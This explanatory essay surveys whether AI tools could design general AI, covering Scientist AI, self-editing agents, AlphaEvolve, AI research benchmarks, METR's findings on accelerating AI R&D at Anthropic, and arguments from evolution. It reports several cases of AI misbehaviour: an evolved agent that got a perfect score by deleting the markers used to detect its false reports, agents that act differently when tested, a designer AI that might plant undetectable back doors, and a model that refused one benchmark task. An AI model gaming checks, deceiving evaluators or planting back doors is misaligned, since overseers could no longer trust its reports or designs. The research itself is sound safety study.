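Karnofsky thought that a general tool would help with the harder task of checking an agent's goals. People could use the tool to experiment safely with a utility function before putting that function into an agent. Drexler adds that developers could ask several independent systems for competing designs and have others look for faults. They could also test many components separately.

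But an agent can pass its tests and still behave differently afterwards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how training can give an agent a goal that matches the intended one in every test situation but differs from it elsewhere. Some AI systems can also recognise when people are testing them and change their behaviour. A tool could try to predict what the finished agent would do, but an accurate prediction might require running much of the agent's computation. The fourth premise is therefore much easier to defend for capability than for safety.

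### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues warn that if the designer is itself an agent, it might also propose code with back doors that people cannot detect, so that the new system serves the designer's goals. This is one of their reasons for proposing "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but does not act. They want people to use it for scientific research, to block dangerous actions by other AI systems, and to help with research on AI more intelligent than people. In that research, people would ask it whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to design one. The proposal adds a safety motive for the request in the third premise, because people may want such an agent to defend them against a hostile one and would rather take its design from a system without goals.

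The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, giving more weight to those that are simple and predict the data well. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. The system could also suggest experiments, favouring those that would best distinguish between the theories. People would run the experiments and add the results to the data. This partly answers the trial-and-error objection, since a tool that chooses informative experiments needs fewer of them.

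The Scientist AI proposal does not answer the circularity objection. Bengio and colleagues hold that an agent needs intelligence, the means to act, and goals, and they want to withhold only the means and the goals. A full Scientist AI would therefore already have general intelligence. People using it to design a general agent would be starting from a general tool, so general AI would already exist.

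Several measures are meant to keep the system from becoming an agent. It would learn from a fixed set of data and keep no memory between questions, so the same question would always get the same answer. The 2025 paper notes that people could turn it into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question. It also warns that some of the dangers of agents could return if people ask for plans of action. Asking for an agent's design is close to asking for such a plan, since the answer is a set of steps for people to carry out.

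Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the safety case mathematically. They would convert most of the training text into records of who said what, so that the predictor learns "this author wrote X" as a fact and has to estimate separately whether X is true. The training must also be "consequence-invariant": nothing in it may reward a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Under stated conditions, they prove that

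probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

They group possible predictors by how far each falls short of the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training favours any of them, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

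The paper predicts that *R* will be tiny because the harms it considers would require either very large errors or many coordinated ones, with the predictor repeatedly underestimating danger in just the right places. It predicts that *C* will be small because consequence-invariant training gives no reward for such a pattern. The paper argues that even if a network developed a hidden goal, it would still have to produce the same rare pattern of errors to do serious harm. But the theorem does not establish that either number is small. That depends on the arguments about coordination and training, which nobody has yet confirmed on a full-scale system. The paper also gives requirements for converting the text, but no finished method.

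The result also covers only part of the tool route. It limits the chance that the predictor itself steers people towards a harmful outcome, such as by deliberately sabotaging a design. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes, misuse by people, and the safety of agents people build on top of the predictor. Even without sabotage, a tool could still design a dangerous agent by mistake, or because somebody asked for one.

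By 2026 Bengio was working on agents too. He told Wiblin that the world was demanding them, and that an honest predictor could be used to build one. People would ask the predictor how likely each action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then use the answers to select actions. This is wrapping, as in Tallinn's master loop, with a safety condition added. Bengio believes that similar mathematics can give such an agent the same kind of guarantee. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build Scientist AI, describes agentic versions as current research.

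Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail. Building a model on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions of dollars, and LawZero had raised about $35 million by April 2026. Critics worry that the project will come too late.

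## What AI systems that design AI have achieved

Experiments can partly settle whether a tool can become good at AI design before general AI exists. In most experiments so far, a language model rewrites the program around a trained model, because these programs are short and quick to test. In a smaller number, a system searches for better algorithms or a model chooses which research experiments to run. Those skills are closer to what a designer of general AI would need.

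### Agent programs around a fixed model

A coding agent such as Codex is a trained language model inside an ordinary program called a wrapper. A language model can rewrite the wrapper in minutes, but training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) automated the writing of such programs. A "meta agent", itself a language model, looks through an archive of earlier designs, describes an idea for a new agent and writes the code. It reviews its work twice to check that the idea is new. The software then tests the agent on questions from its intended field, and the meta agent can try up to five times to fix errors. This is a small version of the tool route, since people ask one system for an agent and test what it gives them. But the same unchanged meta agent does all the designing, even after it produces better agents.

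A group that included Clune removed this limit by letting agents edit their own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took the name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Since such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to real AI systems, their version tests each change instead:

1. The archive starts with one simple agent. It uses Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two abilities, running commands and editing whole files.
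2. The software picks a parent from the archive at random. Agents have better odds if they score well and have few offspring.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own tests and proposes one new feature. It then receives this proposal as a programming task and makes the change, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark problems. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
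5. Every agent that runs and can edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The process then returns to step 2.

Step 2 keeps the search from concentrating on one early success. As a simplified example, suppose an agent's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of offspring. An agent that scores 40% and has seven offspring gets a weight of 5, while one that scores 30% and has one offspring gets 15, so the lower-scoring agent is three times as likely to be the next parent.

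The main run used SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems from open-source Python projects. It took about two weeks and produced 80 new agents, the best of which solved 50% of the test problems, up from 20% for the first agent. Later agents could view specific lines of a file and replace specific pieces of text. They also made several attempts at a problem and used a model to pick the best. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have missed it.

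Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the method to find out which parts mattered. In one, the first agent did all the designing, as the meta agent had in 2024, and progress soon slowed. The other had no archive and each new agent replaced the last, so one bad edit made later improvements harder. The full method beat both, and its best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent that people had designed for SWE-bench, but not the leading closed-source ones.

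Small tests can overstate how good the best agent from such a search is. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the best agent solved 38% of a 50-problem sample but only 30.7% of the full set. The first agent scored about 14% on both. Chance typically shifts a score on 50 problems by six or seven percentage points, and choosing the highest scorer from many agents favours those whose scores were raised by chance.

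The gains carried over to other models and tests, but unevenly:

| Test of the evolved agent | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the original model | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

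The evolved program helped a newer Claude model even more than it helped the original model, but it helped o3-mini much less. The 4.5-point gain in the last row may be partly luck, since it is only about one standard error if each agent attempted 200 problems.

The language model stayed the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite the script that trains their model, but they did not attempt this because it takes so much computation. Their results therefore answer only part of the circularity objection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far from general AI and still improved an agent's design, and nobody had to define general intelligence for it. But the improved agents drew their abilities from a model that people had trained, and no limited system designed a new model with abilities that the system lacked.

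An agent can also raise its score without getting better at the task. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the method to reduce agents' false reports about the programs they had run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring software used to detect such reports. The archive records every edit, so people can find this kind of cheating afterwards if they look for it.

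### The successors of 2025 and 2026

Most later systems change how the search picks parents or how much evidence an agent sees before it edits itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, discussed in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges an agent by its descendants, because an agent that solves problems well may still produce poor offspring. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents as a system that picks two parents at a time for performance and novelty and pools the records of their work.

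In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent study its attempts at several tasks together, or compare its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another line of descent. They prove that this speeds up the search if each change adds a fixed amount to the score, regardless of the other changes. That condition may not hold for AI systems in general, because their components can clash.

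The original Darwin Gödel Machine relied on the assumption that an agent that got better at programming would also get better at editing itself. This is reasonable for coding agents, because editing an agent is a programming task, but it would not apply to agents that do other work, such as reviewing essays. *Hyperagents* (2026) therefore makes the editing procedure editable too. Each agent has one part that does the task and another that produces the agent's next version, and the agent can rewrite both.

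*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists higher scores for two later systems, 56.7% and 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench problems. These systems used different language models from the 2025 system, so the scores do not show how much of the rise came from better self-editing and how much from better models.

### Algorithms, and the combination of both routes

The same kind of loop can improve an algorithm instead of an agent. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, announced by Google DeepMind in 2025. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores each candidate. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps that follow. The software takes earlier programs from a database and prompts language models to modify them. It then compiles and scores the results,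 and adds only the highest-ranked correct programs to the database. To keep the programs varied, it can run several separate populations, called islands, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as "at its heart" an evolutionary system, in which the language model produces the mutations and the evaluator is the fitness function. AlphaEvolve therefore combines the two indirect routes to general AI, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. This combination is only a few years old. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), which also combines the two routes to evolve optimisation algorithms, cites a 2023 system, Evolution through Large Models, as an early example.

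Language models and evolutionary selection make up for each other's weaknesses. Fogel's evolutionary algorithm flipped digits at random, but a random change to a working program usually breaks it. A language model can propose changes that run and that draw on published methods. Many of its proposals still don't help, and selection removes those. Turing expected that an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness would work much faster than natural selection. An agent that reads its own test logs before editing itself does a simple version of that tracing.

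The success of combining language models with simulated evolution is only weak evidence of what simulated evolution can do alone, because the language models had already learned from a huge amount of human writing. A search that started without that knowledge would have to discover much more.

AlphaEvolve's uses include data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication, according to the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025). Faster matrix multiplication matters directly for AI because training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up one such operation by 23%, and that this cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. The overall saving was small because the operation took up only a small part of the training. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it slightly shortened the training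 of their successors. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another group's open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

People still have to specify what counts as a better program, and this can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and adjusting the goals before the system reached valid solutions. Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can often check an answer exactly. Writing an evaluator for general intelligence would be much harder, and Karnofsky doubted that anybody could do it without a theory of intelligence.

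Oh and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, used a different method to automate a more basic part of AI design (*Nature*, 2025). In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and researchers normally write the rule that determines how it changes after each batch of experience. In this work, a second neural network supplied the rule instead. A population of agents learned by this rule in many simulated environments, while an outer process kept adjusting the second network so that the agents would earn more reward. The resulting rule beat all existing ones on a standard set of Atari video games. It also beat several leading rules on tests that had played no part in its discovery.

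This is stronger evidence against the circularity objection than the self-editing agents. The outer process had no general abilities, yet it found a better learning rule than the experts had. It used gradients instead of a language model or random mutations, which suggests that skill at one part of AI design can come from a narrow system. But people still chose the environments and the form of the network. Games also supply a clear score within minutes, while the trial-and-error objection is about abilities that have no such score.

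### Choosing experiments

An AI researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth the computing time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming. The model under test, called the Researcher, described experiments in words and read reports of the results. A second agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Each run ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total, whichever came first.

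The eight tasks included selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts tried each task, with the same time limits and coding agent but no AI help in choosing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

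The main measure is the compute multiplier, the chip time the expert baseline needed to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needed. If the expert used 40 hours and the model reached the same score in 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, while OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks, one of which Opus 5.5 refused to do, and results varied greatly between them.

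Before December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then, it has doubled about every three months. The models' final scores, regardless of how long they took to reach, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The speed at which recent models reach good results has therefore improved much faster than the results themselves. Greater speed would help a tool redesign systems like today's, but a general agent may require better designs than people have found so far, and the slower trend is more relevant to finding those.

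Jaffe and Sherburn also used a language model to compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature, and it found no new component in any of them. A check of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs found none either. The human experts did not invent anything new in these tasks either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing one and 8% modified one substantially. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, so the test measures skill in using known methods and does not show whether models can find new ones.

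The experts were still better at telling real improvements from noise. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Karnofsky had this kind of mistake in mind when he doubted that a tool could tell whether its new code was better.

To test how much the models depended on a clear score, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule and the validation data (examples set aside for checking progress) on four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, the drops could be due to chance, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had access to the scores. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to resemble the hidden test,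 while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which was often a poor guide.

A tool can also avoid some trials by predicting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same runs, and asked them to predict the scores. Guessing that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.608 on their scale, and random variation between runs makes it impossible to get below about 0.211. The best models closed about half of that gap. This result and the compute multiplier weaken the trial-and-error objection by showing that a good designer needs fewer trials, though the final design still has to be tested.

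Cheating was rare among the best models. An automated auditor checked submissions for rule violations, and Jaffe and Sherburn discarded those with violations they confirmed. The most common offence was training on the validation data. The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from the current leading models. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute this partly to having designed the prompts and tasks to discourage cheating. Ordinary research has fewer such protections. It also involves slower feedback than these tasks, most of which took under ten minutes to score, and experiments much too large for one chip.

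### Choosing what to work on

People give the Researcher in *TasteVal* its problem. Models are weaker when they have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so 60% is about two standard errors better than guessing.

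*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers later published in four areas of AI. The agents fell well short, and they were worse at turning research directions into concrete approaches than at finding the directions people were working on. The test rewards agreement with human researchers, though, so a good idea that nobody else had would lower an agent's score.

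In another test, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had models design new evaluations as part of the work behind *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is a significant weakness for the tool route, because if a tool cannot design good tests, people have to judge its other designs themselves.

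These results partly support the first premise of the tool route. Models can surpass experts at one part of AI research while lagging at others, so the skills arrive separately. But the lagging skills are mostly those that lack a quick, automatic score. If AI systems gain those skills only when they have also caught up with people in most other fields, Karnofsky's circularity returns and the tool offers little shortcut.

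### The acceleration at Anthropic

Benchmarks measure individual skills. It is harder to establish whether AI is speeding up the whole process of building better AI. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. They judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

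Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the measurement behind this judgement. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the score has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

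METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. He adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the figure may not apply to messier work.

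Training compute is not the only kind that matters, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy more of it. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>,

where labour includes the work of AI systems. If only labour increases, it has to grow about 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. If the company doubles both, progress also doubles, but labour contributes a factor of only 1.46 and compute the other 1.37. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. His argument does not dispute that progress has sped up, and in his account the extra computing power is partly a response to AI's help.

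Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She reasons that algorithms are only one source of progress, so algorithmic progress must have sped up more than overall progress, perhaps by a factor of two to three. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must have grown by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises the figure to about ten because easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Growth in research compute of the kind Tadepalli describes would lower this estimate.

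Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But such reports are weak evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public figures depend heavily on unreleased models, and that without those models one could argue that the rate of progress has hardly changed apart from one jump.

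Even if the estimate is right, it describes people and AI systems working together, so it does not show how far the AI systems would get if people only made the request and checked the result, as in the tool route. It does add evidence that AI contributes to the trained models themselves, which the self-editing agents in the experiments left unchanged.

Anthropic bases its own statements on a threshold in its safety policy. According to Cotra, the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR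 calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it.

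## The argument from evolution, and whether engineers would follow it

Evolution produced human minds without a designer or foresight. The case for simulated evolution starts from this fact, whereas the tool route starts from AI systems that people have already built. Several authors have argued from the evolution of human minds that general AI is within reach, though not all of them expected people to copy the process.

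### Chalmers's two premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, states the argument in two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce human-level AI before long.

He concludes that human-level AI will arrive "before long", by which he means within centuries, unless a "defeater" prevents it. A defeater is anything that stops people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban on research. The term does not cover everything that might prevent human-level AI, since the conclusion would then be trivial.

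Chalmers supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution worked without intelligence or planning. People have both, so they should be able to get the same result much faster. A critic could answer that evolution had something people cannot reproduce, such as an enormously complex history or great luck. Chalmers therefore adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Anyone who thinks evolution needed extraordinary luck must then reject the first premise instead of the second. The change clarifies where the disagreement lies but gives no evidence that luck was unimportant.

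In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers the worry about complexity by arguing that an artificial process would only have to resemble the history of life enough to produce an intelligent system, and could take a very different path. He admits he has no knockdown argument that people could do this within centuries, and he gives the evolutionary argument "a secondary role". His main argument is that people will be able to simulate a human brain.

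### Moravec's comparison with flight

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1978) had made a similar case from the history of flight in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and people surpassed them within a few decades of the first aeroplanes. Moravec generalised that if something has evolved, designing an equally good version is "not an impossibly difficult task".

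His reason is that evolution and engineering both have to search through possible designs. Suppose a device has twelve parts with ten options for each. Testing every combination takes 10<sup>12</sup> trials. If the designer first perfects four groups of three parts separately, each group takes 1,000 trials, so all four take 4,000. Even if fitting the groups together takes another 10,000, the total is only 14,000. The result is probably less efficient than the best possible design, but it is achievable. Evolution also worked in stages, from molecules to cells to organs, so Moravec concluded that a device too difficult for human technology should not exist in nature either.

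This shows that both processes face the same kind of difficulty, but evolution has had far more time. Moravec answered that human culture develops new abilities orders of magnitude faster than evolution does. Even so, engineers have not matched everything in nature. For example, nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from simple chemicals, as many bacteria do.

Moravec also thought computing power was the main obstacle. He estimated that the computers of the 1970s were about a million times too slow to match the human nervous system, and compared AI research to building aeroplanes with engines that were too weak. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, and he thought engineers could refine the design once they had something that worked. He thought the gap could close in ten years and that machines might match people in the 1980s, but they did not.

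*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a file under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disputes the importance of processing power, saying that the ideas of the time might be inadequate even with a billion times more of it. The comments also reject the argument that AI should use neural networks because animals do, since "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". The economist Robin Hanson raised a related point in Hanson and Moravec (1998): a field limited by lack of knowledge need not progress in step with computing power. Later events partly support both sides. Neural networks with vastly more computing power did succeed, but they also needed new ideas, such as the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3.

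The flight comparison also bears on whether engineers have to copy evolution's search. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an imaginary sceptic argues that people may have to evolve flying machines, changing the blueprints after each generation of crashes. The sceptic also doubts that flight will arrive at about the time engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. The essay's historical data show that the sceptic would have been wrong. However, this is a single case, and the result depends on what counts as matching nature. AI Impacts (2020) compared engineered and evolved flight by the mass carried times the distance flown per unit of energy, but noted that one could also compare turning, hovering or landing.

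### Shulman and Bostrom's two versions

Chalmers's second premise does not specify how people would produce human-level AI. They might run a search like evolution's, or they might find an easier method. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate the two possibilities into different arguments:

| Premise | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
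|---|---|---|
| 1′ | Evolution produced human intelligence | The same |
| 2′ | If so, it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce human intelligence | The same |
| 3′ or 3″ | If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers to produce human-level machine intelligence | Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat the relevant work of natural selection on a human timescale |
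| 4′ | If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before long | Not needed |
| Conclusion | Engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long | People will be able to produce it before long by running evolutionary algorithms |

"Non-hard" means that a path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and that evolution would usually find this path on planets with life. If this is false, both arguments fail. The existence of humans does not prove it, because any civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, however unlikely that was.

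The argument from problem difficulty also needs a premise linking what evolution can solve to what engineers can solve. Shulman and Bostrom note that optimism about engineers has to rest on evidence from outside the argument. Too much optimism makes the argument "otiose", or pointless, because if engineers can solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution, it doesn't matter whether intelligence was one of them. The argument is therefore useful only if engineers are good enough to solve problems that are manageable for evolution, but not so good that they could solve almost any problem.

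Some outside evidence is discouraging. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that good ideas usually become harder to find as a field advances. In the United States, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at their usual rate between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, so the industry had to spend far more. But Thorstad is arguing against runaway growth beyond human intelligence, and he grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to the human level. The chip industry also shows that a field can keep advancing despite falling productivity if it adds enough researchers and money.

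Forecasters have much more evidence about AI engineers now than in 2012. They can measure what AI systems do and how quickly they improve, without relying on claims about evolution. The argument from problem difficulty therefore matters less to forecasts, as Shulman and Bostrom warned. It can still give some reason to doubt that an unknown barrier separates today's systems from general AI, as long as its premise about evolution is true.

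The argument from evolutionary algorithms doesn't need such optimism, because the search replaces most of the insight engineers would otherwise need, but it does need an enormous amount of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom judged a straightforward rerun of evolution to be far out of reach, and they could not estimate how much more efficient engineers could make the search. Even if people had enough computing power for such a search, they might have better uses for it.

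### Byrnes's case against the evolution analogy

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that people are unlikely to build general AI the way evolution built the brain. He defines the evolution analogy by three ingredients: an outer algorithm finds an inner one, the outer algorithm does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is the general AI by itself. He thinks general AI could easily have two of these but not all three. The outer algorithm can be any automated search, including gradient descent, so his criticism covers more than simulated evolution.

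He prefers to compare the human genome to the code that engineers write for a learning system. The engineers take the place of evolution, a person's learning during life corresponds to training, and the adult corresponds to the trained model. His view is compatible with the argument from problem difficulty, since he expects engineers to succeed and disputes only the method.

Byrnes's first argument comes from earlier attempts to imitate nature. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, and early roboticists from the way animals move. Researchers in artificial photosynthesis are trying to turn sunlight into fuel. All of them studied how the natural system worked, then built and tested their own designs. Byrnes knew of no case where people used an evolution-like search to find a whole design, though some used searches for narrow questions, such as which molecule to put in a particular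 spot. A commenter on the essay objected that machine learning is different because it already relies on massive automated searches. Byrnes conceded that historical comparisons have limits, and that AI researchers would probably think of an evolutionary method where roboticists would not.

He also explains why a search might be good at designing some programs but bad at designing learning algorithms. Searches work best for programs that need little computing power to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier, for example, can run thousands of times a second and has to deal with the shape and colour of everything it might see. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, and Byrnes believes that they depend on a few simple principles.

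### Slow tests

The time needed for testing matters most if each candidate has to learn about the world from scratch, as a human child does. Byrnes expects one such test to take at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year. The tests would then provide very little information to guide the search. If each test takes a month and the search keeps the better of two versions, each choice provides at most one bit, so ten years of testing provide at most 120 bits. Testing 1,000 versions at once and keeping the best provides about ten bits a month, or 1,200 in ten years. Combining the best parts of several versions could provide more. Byrnes compares this with AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the game *StarCraft II*, whose training drew on many gigabytes of information.

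He thinks that with so little information, a search could only adjust a learning algorithm that people had designed. This could still be important. He guesses that the connections between the regions of the human neocortex might take hundreds or a few thousand bits to specify, which is within reach of a slow search, though he would still count this as tuning.

Engineers could shorten the tests by giving each candidate some knowledge to start with. Byrnes considers several ways of doing this, and also a system that never stops training:

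| Where the system's knowledge comes from | Byrnes's judgement |
|---|---|
| The inner algorithm learns everything from the beginning in each test | The tests are too slow for a search to do most of the design |
| Each version inherits what the last one learned | People must design a format for the knowledge, so they do much of the design |
| People write the starting knowledge | People do much of the design here too |
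| The search supplies the starting knowledge, and the inner algorithm extends it alone | This fits the analogy but would be hard to train |
| The outer algorithm keeps changing the inner one while people use the system | This is plausible, but the inner algorithm is not the general AI by itself |

He regards the fourth option as the weakest point in his case. His objection is that a system that starts with a lot of knowledge has less need to learn during a test, so the search gives little reward for learning ability. Evolution avoided this problem because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to describe the more than 100 trillion connections in the neocortex, so human brains had to learn.

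*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* gives another reason engineers would not copy evolution. The best known way to get a capable system from a given amount of computation is to train one large model rather than split the computation among millions of tiny models with slightly different designs. Engineers can use small models to tune the training method and then do one large run, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

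### The running cost of designs nobody understands

Byrnes also expects a program found by search to run inefficiently. Two neural networks of the same design carry out almost the same sequence of operations, mostly matrix multiplications, whatever each has learned. If a network needs to sort a list, it has to do so through matrix multiplications, although a computer chip has much faster ways of sorting. An engineer who knew the system needed to sort lists would write ordinary code to do it. Byrnes thinks the difference in efficiency could be many orders of magnitude.

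A commenter replied that engineers can choose a network design that suits the most efficient hardware, and expected the overhead to be well below tenfold for almost any useful algorithm. Byrnes doubted this, at least for an older type of network running tree search, which explores many possible sequences of moves. Neither offered measurements. Coding agents have since made the problem less serious, because a language model can write and run a sorting program instead of sorting a list itself. This does not help with operations inside the model that nobody has identified, because people cannot write efficient replacements for them.

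### Have searches found learning algorithms?

Byrnes wrote of the learning algorithms his readers would know: "None of them were discovered by an automated search over a space of algorithms." Commenters named exceptions, including AutoML-Zero, a project that evolved simple learning programs from basic mathematical operations. They also cited a 2021 paper by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which a search arrived at temporal-difference learning, a well-known method that adjusts each prediction to agree better with later ones.

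Byrnes replied that the second search had found only one small part of a system, the loss function, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce. People had written the thousands of lines of code around it. The choice of loss function contained at most 104 bits of information, which corresponds to about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> options, a tiny share of all possible algorithms. The researchers had deliberately included known methods among those options, and they could explain why the winning formula worked.

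Other work predates his essay. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2020 paper by Oh and colleagues, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, and *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) cites a 2019 paper on learned update rules. The claim was already false in 2021 if it means that no search had ever found a learning algorithm, but it was much more reasonable if it refers only to the famous algorithms that most researchers used.

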